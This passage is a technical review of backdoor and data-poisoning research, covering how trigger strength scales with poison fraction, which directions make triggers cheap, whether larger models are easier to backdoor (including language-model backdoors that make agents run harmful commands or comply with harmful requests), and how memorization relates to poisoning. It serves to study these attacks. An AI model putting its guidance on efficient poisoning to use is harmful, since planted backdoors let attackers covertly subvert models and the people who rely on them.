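Their evidence on direction is also limited. In a simulation with two Gaussian classes, triggers worked best along the direction of smallest variance, but that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the classes, and either property could explain the result. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* provides a better test. It used 20 directions as triggers, covering the full range of variances in photographs of airplanes and cars, and trained a ResNet-18 on each with the same trigger strength. The attack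 worked best along low-variance directions.

### A stronger trigger in training than in use

An attacker can put a stronger trigger in the poisoned examples than on the inputs they later want misclassified. This might seem bound to help, but *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* shows that it can weaken the attack. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the weight on the trigger direction is approximately

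aα / (b + cα²)

where α is the trigger's strength in training and *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. The weight grows with α at first, peaks at α = √(b/c) and then declines.

Training with a stronger trigger makes the classifier respond less to a weak one, because the classifier can fit a strong trigger with a small weight. To raise a score by 4, it needs a weight of 8 for a trigger of strength 0.5, but only 2 for a trigger of strength 2. An attacker who trains with strength 2 and then applies the trigger at strength 0.5 therefore raises the score by only 1. However, a trigger that is too weak in training leaves little for the classifier to learn.

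The ResNet-18 behaved the same way with a patch trigger. When the trigger strength at test time was fixed, the attack success rate rose with the training strength, peaked and then fell. Clean accuracy kept rising, because the easily fitted examples interfered less with the clean task. In the other results in this section, the trigger has the same strength in training and at test time.

### Three clusters and one neuron

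Seddik and Seddik worked out how the required strength depends on the poison fraction in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form three Gaussian clusters with the same spread:

- Clean inputs of the class under attack are centred at μ and have the label +1.
- Clean inputs of the target class are centred at −μ and have the label −1.
- Poisoned inputs are centred at μ + αv and have the label −1, where *v* is the trigger's direction, a vector of length 1.

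The poison fraction π is the share of the attacked class that is poisoned. Because the two classes are equally common, π = 1% means 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned. *S* is the distance from each clean cluster to the boundary, in units of the noise. At *S* = 1.5, the best classifier classifies 93.3% of clean inputs correctly.

The classifier is a single neuron that computes

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

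and chooses a class by the sign of the result. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second takes one feature of the input, its component along a direction *u*, and squares it. Training sets *w*, β and *c* by minimizing squared error, as if there were unlimited data.

Seddik and Seddik compared two choices of *u*. With frozen features, *u* stays at a random direction, as in what is often called lazy training, where a network's internal representation hardly changes. In a high-dimensional space a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the trigger, so the squared feature can't detect it, and the neuron behaves like a linear classifier. With learned features, *u* points in the direction where triggered inputs stand out most from the noise. Training then makes β negative, so an unusually large value of the squared feature pushes the score toward the attacker's class. Without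 poisoned data, β would be zero and the squared feature would not affect the score.

The analysis assumes that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. If the trigger pointed from one class toward the other, a strong enough version would fool even a cleanly trained classifier, and the attacker wouldn't need to poison the training data.

### Why the exponents differ

Let *t* be an input's component along the trigger direction, measured in standard deviations of the clean data. For clean inputs *t* is around 0, and for triggered inputs it is around some larger number *A*. If the trigger direction is one of the data's principal directions of variation, *A* is the trigger's length divided by the standard deviation in that direction.

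With frozen features, the neuron can use only *t*. Least squares gives *t* a weight that reflects how strongly it correlates with the attacker's label. Poisoned examples make up a share π of their class, and each has a *t* value near *A*, so while the attack is weak the weight is proportional to πA. On a triggered input, the neuron multiplies that weight by *A*, so the trigger moves the score by an amount proportional to πA². The trigger strength needed for a given effect is therefore proportional to π^(−1/2), which means that with 100 times less poison, the trigger must be 10 times stronger.

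With learned features, the neuron can use t², which is about A² on a triggered input. Its weight is then proportional to πA², and the trigger moves the score by an amount proportional to πA⁴. The required strength is therefore proportional to π^(−1/4), so with 100 times less poison, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times stronger.

As the poison fraction becomes small, the attack success rate approaches

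Φ(−S + q(1 + 2S²)/S)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The number *q* runs from 0, for no effect, to 1, for the greatest possible effect. It equals πA²/(πA² + 2) with frozen features and πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) with learned ones. Reaching a given success rate takes the same *q* in both cases, which Seddik and Seddik call κ. The ratio of the two required strengths is therefore

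[κ / ((1 − κ)π)]^(1/4)

For S = 1.5 and a 90% success rate, κ is 0.76 and κ/(1 − κ) is 3.14. At π = 0.01 the ratio is the fourth root of 314, or about 4.2. The table gives the required strengths in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction.

| Poison fraction of the attacked class | Frozen features | Learned features | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 6 | 4.2 |
| 0.0001 | 251 | 19 | 13 |

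Clean accuracy hardly changes in either case. The poison makes the neuron slightly worse on one class and better on the other by almost the same amount, so the net change is proportional to the square of the poison fraction π, which is one part in 10,000 when π is 1%.

Since *t*² is the same for *t* and −*t*, a neuron that relies on its squared feature should respond equally to the trigger and to the reversed trigger, which subtracts the vector instead of adding it.

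Seddik and Seddik offer the fourth-root law to explain why the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the corpus grows, but the law explains this only partly. If the corpus is 100 times larger and the number of poisoned documents is the same, the poison fraction is 100 times smaller, so by this law the trigger would still have to be 3.2 times stronger.

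Peinemann and colleagues give a much steeper rule for an attacker with a single poisoned example. In linear regression, the training strength in their proof grows roughly in proportion to the size of the training set, so with 100 times more data, the example must be about 100 times stronger for the proof to guarantee success. Weaker examples may also work.

### Which directions are cheap

In Seddik and Seddik's formulas, A = αT, where α is the trigger's strength and T² = v′Σ⁻¹v. Here v is the trigger's direction and Σ is the covariance matrix of the clean data within each class. The required α is proportional to 1/T for both frozen and learned features, so a trigger can be weaker in a direction where T is larger.

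Their text misidentifies these directions when it states that "a trigger along a direction of large within-class variance is cheaper." The formula contains the inverse of the covariance matrix, so *T* is large where the variance is small. If the data have a variance of 4 in some principal direction, then T² = 1/4 and T = 0.5. If the variance is 0.01, then T² = 100 and T = 10, so the trigger can be 20 times weaker in the second direction.

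The mistake is in the interpretation and doesn't affect the theorems. The formula itself agrees with Wang and colleagues' analysis and with *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, which both favour the direction of smallest variance. (Wang and colleagues make a similar slip in one line of their proof, writing "minimize" where their bound requires the maximum of the same quantity, but the direction in their theorem is correct.) As the variance approaches zero, *T* grows without limit and the required strength approaches zero. The unused directions of the previous section are this limiting case.

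The trigger's direction can therefore matter more than feature learning. In the example, moving the trigger from the noisy direction to the quiet one cuts the required strength 20-fold. Learning the feature cuts it 4-fold at a poison fraction of 0.01 and 13-fold at 0.0001.

The mistake also changes what the paper's experiments represent. Seddik and Seddik used the direction of largest variance as the trigger to simulate a stealthy attacker, but by their formula, that direction requires the longest trigger. The exponents should be the same in any direction, since *T* only multiplies the strength, but a trigger of the same length in another direction could have been more effective.

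### How well the experiments support the theory

Seddik and Seddik measured the trigger strength needed for success rates of 60% and 90% at poison fractions from 0.01 to 0.36. On synthetic data and three image datasets, the required strength followed power laws in the poison fraction, with exponents close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the neuron with the learned feature. The 13-fold advantage at a fraction of 0.0001 is therefore extrapolated from fractions at least 100 times larger.

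They report training the neuron on 10,000 points drawn from Gaussian clusters, not on the images themselves. They set the clusters' means and covariances to values estimated from each pair of classes. The results show that the formulas work for Gaussian data that matches the images in these two statistics, which is a weaker test than real photographs would be.

On the digits 3 and 8, with 1% of the attacked class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack success rate was 97% for the model with the learned feature and 15% for the linear model without it. But their clean accuracy also differed, at 97% and 85%. The linear model already misclassified 15% of clean inputs, so it may not have responded to the trigger at all. The theory predicts equal clean accuracy, so the models must also have differed in something other than their response to the trigger.

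The synthetic data allow a fairer comparison, because both models had a clean accuracy of 93%. At the same poison fraction, a trigger of strength 1 succeeded 8% of the time against either model. At strength 5, it succeeded 70% of the time with the learned feature and 33% without it. The learned feature still gave a clear advantage, but a much smaller one than on the digits.

Seddik and Seddik also trained a full neural network in both regimes, once with its features frozen and once with them free to change. On all four datasets, the network that learned its features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction. This is the best evidence that the effect extends beyond a single neuron, though it doesn't establish that larger networks follow the fourth-root law.

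The theory also simplifies the problem by setting the feature direction by hand. Seddik and Seddik let training choose the direction in an example with a poison fraction of 0.1. The learned direction had 95% of the greatest possible overlap with the trigger at A = 4 but only 64% at A = 16. The attack success rate was still within three percentage points of the best possible with any direction. Partial overlap is often enough because the squared feature matters more than the linear term once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum, where π is the poison fraction. This threshold is 32% for π = 0.01 and 10% for π = 0.0001. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically has an overlap of about 2%, well below both thresholds.

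Learning the feature doesn't raise the highest success rate an attacker can reach. As the trigger gets stronger, the success rate levels off at Φ((1 + S²)/S) when the poison fraction is small, which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. With a very strong trigger, training brings the average score of triggered inputs to −1, but inputs still vary along the direction that separates the classes, so a few end up with a positive score. The maximum is never below 97.7%, so it hardly limits an attacker. It may also be specific to squared error, which penalizes scores below −1 as well as above it.

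### The same number of weights, a different vulnerability

The two versions of the neuron have the same number of adjustable weights, because *u* is fixed before training in both. They differ only in where *u* points, yet one needs a trigger 4 to 13 times as strong as the other in the worked example. Both have enough capacity for the backdoor, since even the linear version reaches 90% success if the trigger is strong enough. Spare capacity alone therefore can't determine how vulnerable a model is. It also matters whether the model has a feature that responds to the trigger, and ordinary training on poisoned data can produce one.

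The full network is a less decisive case because freezing its features reduces what training can change. Someone who favours the capacity explanation could argue that the frozen network has less effective capacity, even though it is the same size.

Extra capacity could narrow the gap between frozen networks and networks that learn features. The theory's frozen model has one random feature, but a wide frozen network has many, and training can combine their squares. With enough features, some combination would equal the square of the input's component along the trigger, and the frozen network could detect the trigger as efficiently as one that had learned the feature. For inputs of 3,072 numbers, matching every possible trigger direction exactly would take about 4.7 million random features, and far more data than a single learned feature requires. Measuring the required trigger strength in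 frozen networks of increasing width would show whether extra capacity can substitute for feature learning.

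## Whether larger models are easier to backdoor

Freezing a network's features changes how easily it learns a trigger without changing its size. The claim that more spare capacity makes a model easier to backdoor is about the effect of size. Few experiments vary size alone, because larger models often also get more data, come from different developers or are better at the clean task.

The 2023 evaluation of image triggers and the 2024 insurance study, both quoted earlier in support of the claim, belong to an older line of work on classifiers. The insurance study covered neural networks and boosted decision trees, which differ in much more than capacity, so experiments that vary size within one kind of model are more informative.

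### Small models that resist

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models that learn to match images with captions. An image network and a text network each turn their input into an embedding vector, and training pulls each image's embedding towards its caption's. The trigger was a small checkerboard patch, and the poisoned examples paired patched images with captions for the attacker's target class.

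If the backdoor works, the model represents unrelated images similarly when they contain the patch. In one backdoored model, pairs of ordinary images had an average similarity of about 0.1, and pairs with the patch had 0.78. Carlini and Terzis divided this kind of gap by the normal spread of similarities to get a backdoor z-score. They trained eight models for each setting. Models with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor. Those with 5 million sometimes scored 5.4 and sometimes 0.3, and those with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

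Carlini and Terzis conclude that the attack succeeds consistently once a model has enough capacity. But it succeeded on some 5-million-parameter models and failed on others, so that size is enough to hold the backdoor and the failures must have another cause. The larger models were also more accurate on clean data, so they may have learned everything better, including the trigger.

Experiments in federated learning gave a similar result. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues planted backdoors that made a shared model misclassify rare but natural inputs, such as photographs of one airline's planes. On CIFAR-10, they found a wide version of an image network easier to backdoor than a thin one. They also attacked a network that judged the sentiment of tweets, with internal vectors of size 25, 50, 100 or 200. The backdoor was easy to insert at 100 and above, and harder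 as the vectors shrank.

The small models resisted the backdoor better but were less accurate on the clean task. The excess-capacity explanation predicts this, since a model too small for its clean task has no capacity left for a backdoor. The same result would also appear if small models learned everything less well. In federated learning, honest devices keep training the shared model on clean data, so the experiment measures both whether the model has room for a backdoor and how well the backdoor survives that training.

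### Changing complexity without changing size

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, varied how freely a classifier could use its weights. Training minimized

L(clean data) + β · L(poisoned data) + λ · Ω(w)

where *L* is the loss and Ω(w) measures the size of the weights. The number β runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the poisoned examples count. Raising λ penalizes large weights more heavily, which makes the classifier simpler but leaves it with the same number of weights. Cinà and colleagues measured how fast the loss on triggered test inputs falls as β starts to rise from 0. A steep fall means that the classifier picks up the backdoor readily.

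They trained simple classifiers to separate pairs of classes, such as airplanes and frogs, with 10% of the training data poisoned. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, some settings gave high clean accuracy and an ineffective backdoor. The best settings combined a strong penalty with a smooth boundary. Larger or more visible triggers left fewer such settings. When linear classifiers learned the backdoor, their weights grew, which is consistent with Manoj and Blum's proof that limiting the length of the weights can exclude a trigger.

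These experiments support a version of the dose claim in which a classifier's flexibility matters but its number of parameters does not. They also show that a classifier can be flexible enough to learn the clean task but not the trigger.

Cinà and colleagues then fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of photographs and compared them. Each cell shows the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

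| Poison fraction | Passes over the data | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% / 95.9% | 72.0% / 97.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% / 97.4% | 80.7% / 98.8% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% / 95.7% | 94.4% / 98.3% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% / 97.2% | 95.1% / 98.9% |

The larger network was more vulnerable in every row. But tripling the amount of poison from 5% raised ResNet-18's attack success rate from 41.6% to 88.0% with almost no loss of clean accuracy, so it had enough capacity for a much stronger backdoor than it learned at 5%. ResNet-50 was also better at the clean task and started from different pretrained features, and either difference could have helped it learn the trigger.

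The slope at β = 0 predicted these differences poorly. Cinà and colleagues had to approximate it for neural networks. In their finest approximation, ResNet-18 scored 0.9955 out of 1 after ten passes at both poison fractions, even though the attack success rate was 41.6% at one fraction and 88.0% at the other.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Experiments on language models cover a much wider range of sizes. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The models were normally trained on 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models also saw more clean text. Models of every size learned the gibberish backdoor from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model, more than 20 times their share for the largest.

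If the dose claim were true and clean data made no difference, the larger models should have needed fewer poisoned documents. But clean data might dilute the poison, and the larger models' greater susceptibility might have offset the dilution. Souly and colleagues raise this possibility and cite earlier work by Bowen and colleagues, which found larger language models more susceptible to poisoning.

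Some of their runs help to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. They also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the standard amount of text. The attack was similarly effective on the smaller model trained on about 24 billion tokens and the larger one trained on about 20 billion, so size made little difference when the amount of clean text was nearly the same. The runs with larger models include no such pair.

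Other experiments suggest that adding clean data does little to weaken a backdoor attack. Souly and colleagues tested checkpoints of a 6.9-billion-parameter model taken after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. At each checkpoint, a strong backdoor required about four batches of poisoned data. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also had little effect on the attack. Carlini and Terzis had earlier found the same with images. With 300 poisoned examples, their attack worked equally well whether the training set had 50,000 images or 3 million, although with only 75 poisoned examples it weakened when the training set exceeded a million images.

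"Near-constant" is a loose description of the number of documents required. The experiment shows only that the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents for every model size. If it had fallen from 240 for the smallest model to 110 for the largest, the results would have looked much the same.

The number of poisoned examples needed also depends on how they are spread through training. When Souly and colleagues packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. If so, the limit would be the amount of training signal, and a larger model would not necessarily need less of it.

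### A study in which size mattered a great deal

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that model size had a strong effect. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then gave each the same clean training to turn it into an agent that issues commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a harmful command. One trigger was text that can occur naturally in a user's request, and the other was a rare string of characters.

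| Parameters | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural trigger | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These percentages are higher than ordinary attack success rates because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. If all prompts were equally susceptible, the figures for the natural trigger would correspond to about 0.4%, 2.3% and 7.9% per attempt, and the average rates would be higher if some prompts were more susceptible than others. The increase with model size is clear either way.

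All three models were trained on the same clean and poisoned text, so this is a better test of size than one in which the corpus grows with the model. The result doesn't show that the smaller models lacked capacity. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through later training. Their measurements before that training can't test this, because the models had not yet learned the chat format of the test prompts and so rarely showed the backdoor at any size. Testing the association in plain text at that stage would show whether the small models forgot it or never learned it.

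Other comparisons within the study also count against spare capacity as the explanation. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the natural trigger succeeded on 92.7% of prompts when the poisoned documents expressed the association one way and on 3.2% when they expressed it another way, although the model size and share of poison were the same. Results also varied widely between training runs. For the rare string, one run of this model ended at 20.0%, while the average over three runs was 10.5%.

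The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies measured different things. Souly and colleagues measured whether a model learned to produce gibberish during pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured whether a model still carried out a specific action after several rounds of further training. Model size could have little effect on whether a model learns a backdoor but a large effect on whether it keeps the backdoor through later training.

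### Fine-tuned models of many sizes

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into six existing models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model answer harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage a particular person. The table gives the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor of each kind.

| Model | Harmful answers | False "safe" label | Negative tone | Disparagement |
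|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 38% | 100% | 83% | 95% |
| Qwen 4B | 22% | 100% | 85% | 63% |
| OLMo 7B | 64% | 100% | 5% | 92% |
| Llama 8B | 82% | 15% | 71% | 97% |
| Gemma 12B | 79% | 70% | 75% | 55% |
| Llama 70B | 40% | 96% | 8% | 100% |

Hughes and colleagues found no consistent pattern with model size. The models come from four developers, so differences in architecture and earlier training could hide a trend. But the three Llama models also show no general trend. As the parameter count increases from 1 billion to 8 billion to 70 billion, the rate for harmful answers rises and then falls, the rate for the false label falls and then rises, and the rate for negative tone falls throughout. These models belong to different releases, so this comparison is also imperfect.

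Part of the apparent strength of these backdoors was a general loss of refusals. Without the trigger, the backdoored Gemma model still complied with 45% of harmful requests, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 23%. The trigger raised compliance by a further 34 percentage points for Gemma and 59 for Llama.

The false-label backdoor worked every time in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model but only 15% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model's earlier training or the fine-tuning settings are more likely to explain its failures than a lack of capacity, since a model an eighth of its size learned the same backdoor.

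The number of examples needed also differs between behaviours. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) carried out 161 fine-tuning runs of one 4-billion-parameter model. They found that attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, and that no backdoor worked with fewer than 750. Near that threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

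### How many bits a trigger needs

Specifying a trigger takes little storage. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, so a trigger of three tokens takes about 50 bits.

Morris and colleagues estimate that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits. That is enough to store about 72 million triggers of 50 bits each. If the attacker also wanted a different output of 100 random tokens for each trigger, each pair would take about 1,700 bits, and the model could still store about 2 million pairs.

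Applying this rate to a billion parameters is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues' table of measurements on random strings covers models with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters, and a billion is about 150 times their largest. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit, so doubling the precision added little. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 3.95 bits per parameter when they fully fine-tuned a model with 2.2 million parameters, and 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter in LoRA adapters for the same model. The random-label experiments in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* gave a much lower rate, but it doesn't change the conclusion.

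| Model | Bits per parameter | Total storage | Three-token triggers it could name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, rate from Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 billion bits | 72 million |
| 1 billion parameters, rate from *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.78 | 780 million bits | 16 million |
| LoRA adapter with 550,000 parameters, measured by Tan and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.2 million bits | 24,000 |

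The same arithmetic casts doubt on the idea that Carlini and Terzis's smallest model was short of storage. Their patch was 16 by 16 pixels. Storing it pixel by pixel, with three colour channels of 8 bits each, would take 6,144 bits, and a regular checkerboard needs far fewer. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters could store 3.6 million bits. The rate for image networks may be quite different, but it would have to be several hundred times lower for the patch not to fit.

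A working backdoor requires more than storing a description of the trigger. The model must also detect the trigger in unfamiliar surroundings, connect it to the attacker's output and leave other behaviour unchanged. Storage capacity in bits does not measure how hard that computation is. A small network might be able to store a trigger patch but lack the layers or features to recognize it in any photograph. The calculation therefore rules out a shortage of storage, but very small models, at least, might still lack the computing ability a backdoor needs.

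Language models trained on large corpora may have no spare storage, but a backdoor can still fit. If the model were completely full, storing a 50-bit trigger would displace about one part in 72 million of what it held. A successful backdoor is therefore not evidence that a large model had idle capacity.

Tan and colleagues' experiments show that the amount a model actually stores can depend on more than its number of parameters. On a frozen model with 500 million parameters, an adapter that modified the MLP layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of almost equal size that modified the attention layers stored 0.53. In a smaller model with frozen random weights, an adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter because the model's outputs were too small to express a confident prediction. Multiplying the outputs by a single trainable number raised this to 3.23.

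The training method can matter even more. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers to some training examples and trained the same adapter, with the same capacity, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answer, stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning, which only rewards answers the model produces itself, stored none, because the model rarely or never guessed a secret.

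Limited storage capacity therefore rarely prevents a backdoor in models above a small size, and it can't explain why an attack fails on a model with billions of parameters. In models of a fixed size, the amount and form of the poisoned data, the training method and chance all changed the outcome.

### Many triggers in one model

Under Manoj and Blum's theorem, a classifier can hold as many backdoors at once as there are sets it can memorize, but the experiments described so far rarely plant more than a few in one model. Gaperon, for example, has two. In their two-class problems, Cinà and colleagues wanted triggered images of each class to receive the other class's label, so they gave each class its own trigger. A linear classifier can't do this with one trigger, because adding the same pattern to every image shifts every score by the same amount, and the two classes need shifts in opposite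 directions.

Tan and colleagues' adapter experiments indicate how many separate associations a small set of weights can hold. They trained the 550,000-parameter adapter on 1,600 sequences of 64 random tokens, with 704 bits of information in each sequence. The adapter stored 93% of the total, leaving about 50 bits per sequence unknown. At least 11 of those bits are needed to specify which of the 1,600 sequences is meant. Once the first few tokens have identified a sequence, the model must therefore be able to predict most of the rest, much as if those tokens were a trigger. With 3,200 sequences and the same training time, the adapter stored 54% of the total.

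These sequences are easier to store than backdoors because the adapter was trained on each one in full and never had to recognize its opening in a new context. But each also has its own long random continuation, which makes it harder to store. Thousands of triggers that all lead to the same simple behaviour should need much less storage.

An attacker would probably run out of poisoned data before the model ran out of capacity. If each trigger needed its own 250 documents, as in Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack, a thousand triggers would take 250,000 documents, or about 420 million tokens. That is 0.16% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Recording the thousand triggers would take roughly a millionth of the model's estimated storage capacity. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers learned together need fewer documents each or interfere with one another.

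Similar triggers may be hard for a model to distinguish. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. An attacker who wanted a different output for each name would need to supply examples that teach the model to tell them apart, even though the model has ample capacity to store all three.

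## Memorizing rare examples and the long tail

Excess capacity may explain how a model can learn a trigger, but not why it does. Poisoned examples are a tiny share of the training data and usually contradict the rest of it, so a learner that ignored odd examples would ignore them too. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that such a learner would also lose accuracy on genuine data.

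### The cost of ignoring rare examples

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, photographed close up, in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, so the data has a long tail. Some subpopulations appear only once in the training set, and Feldman calls these examples singletons. If the learner can't infer a singleton's label from the rest of the data, it can fit that label only by memorizing it.

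Memorizing a singleton is worthwhile if its subpopulation makes up about 1/*n* of all data, because similar inputs are then likely to appear again. Feldman calls such subpopulations atypical. If the subpopulation is far rarer, the singleton is an outlier and memorizing it is almost useless. The learner can't distinguish the two cases because it has only one example in each.

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples. Half of all data comes from 500 atypical subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and the other half from 500,000 outlier subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in a million. On average, 184 of the atypical subpopulations and 500 of the outliers will appear exactly once. Memorizing those 184 atypical examples gives the right answer on 18.4% of future inputs. With two labels, guessing is right half the time, so a learner that doesn't memorize examples that appear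 once loses 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. Memorizing the 500 outliers helps with only 0.05% of future inputs, but the learner has to memorize them too because it can't tell them apart from the atypical examples.

In Feldman's theorem, each singleton that the learner gets wrong adds τ₁ to its expected error, compared with the best possible learner:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

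Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E averages over all subpopulations. The chance that a subpopulation appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ₁ is the average frequency of the subpopulations that appear exactly once.

Feldman calculated the added error for a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/*n* and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten classes, guessing is wrong 90% of the time, so guessing on singletons adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or 7 percentage points, to the error. The best possible error is about 15%.

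Failing to memorize rare examples adds almost no error if no subpopulation has a frequency close to 1/*n*. Failing to memorize a mislabelled example from a well-represented subpopulation doesn't add error either, because the other examples reveal the correct label. But if a mislabelled example is the only one from its subpopulation, a learner should still memorize it when the given label is more likely to be right than any other.

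### Measuring memorization

Feldman defines the memorization score of training example *i*, with input x_i and label y_i, as

mem(i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when *i* is in the training set] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i when *i* is left out]

where *h* is the trained model and the probabilities reflect chance in training, such as the random starting weights. If 90% of networks trained on a photograph give it its label, and only 10% of networks trained without it do, the score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A typical photograph scores near zero, because the network would classify it correctly anyway. The average score equals, in expectation, the gap between training and test accuracy. A network with 100% training accuracy and 76% test accuracy would therefore have an average score of about 0.24.

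Leaving out each of 50,000 examples in turn, with enough repetitions to average out chance, would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. Each image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200, so they could use the same networks to score every image. They did the same on ImageNet with 2,000 networks.

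The high-scoring images were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

The theory also predicts that each memorized example helps mainly with inputs like itself. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for training images that had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. Most of these test images depended on a single training image.

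Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. This is good evidence for the theory, although the strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series.

Feldman and Zhang also tried retraining only the last layer, on features from a network that had trained on all the images. Only 38 images then scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. They concluded that most memorization happens before the last layer.

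Later results are mixed. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) used a different estimate of memorization on ImageNet and found that removing the least memorized examples hurt accuracy more than removing the most memorized ones. *When Is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* describes problems in which an accurate learner must store almost everything about many of its training examples, not only their labels. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory by suggesting that memorized rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

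### Poisoned examples as a rare subpopulation

Suppose an attacker adds the same patch to 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and labels them all "cat". A learner with no information about the attack could treat these images as a genuine subpopulation that makes up 1% of the data. If they were genuine, ignoring them could lower accuracy by up to one percentage point. There is more reason to fit them than to fit a singleton, because 500 examples suggest a much more common subpopulation than one does.

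However, this depends on how the learner groups its inputs. Feldman notes that subpopulations depend on the learner's representation and need not match human categories. If the learner does not represent the patch, a triggered dog labelled "cat" is just a mislabelled dog among thousands of correctly labelled ones, and Feldman's argument gives no reason to memorize it. The theory can therefore explain why a learner that represents the patch would fit the poisoned examples, but not why it represents the patch.

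Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the network's predictions towards "cat". Similarly, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball".

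Defenses that limit the effect of a few examples lose accuracy for the reason Feldman gives. In the voting learner described earlier, a singleton reaches only one of the classifiers, and the others outvote that one. In the example with 1,000 training examples, such a learner would lose at least the 9.2 points that come from memorizing singletons. Khaddaj and colleagues similarly say that, to stay accurate, a published voting defense can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples. Not every defense has to lose accuracy this way, because a defender may have evidence besides an example's rarity that it is poisoned.

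### Backdoors made from rare inputs

*Attack of the Tails*, by Wang and colleagues, describes edge-case backdoors, which use inputs that really are rare. The attacker collects natural inputs that seldom or never appear in the training data and gives them the wrong label. The attacker adds no pattern to the inputs, so the backdoor affects only inputs of that kind.

| Inputs | Attacker's label or output | Poisoned training examples |
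|---|---|---|
| Photographs of Southwest Airlines planes | "truck" | 784 (196 photographs, each in four rotations) |
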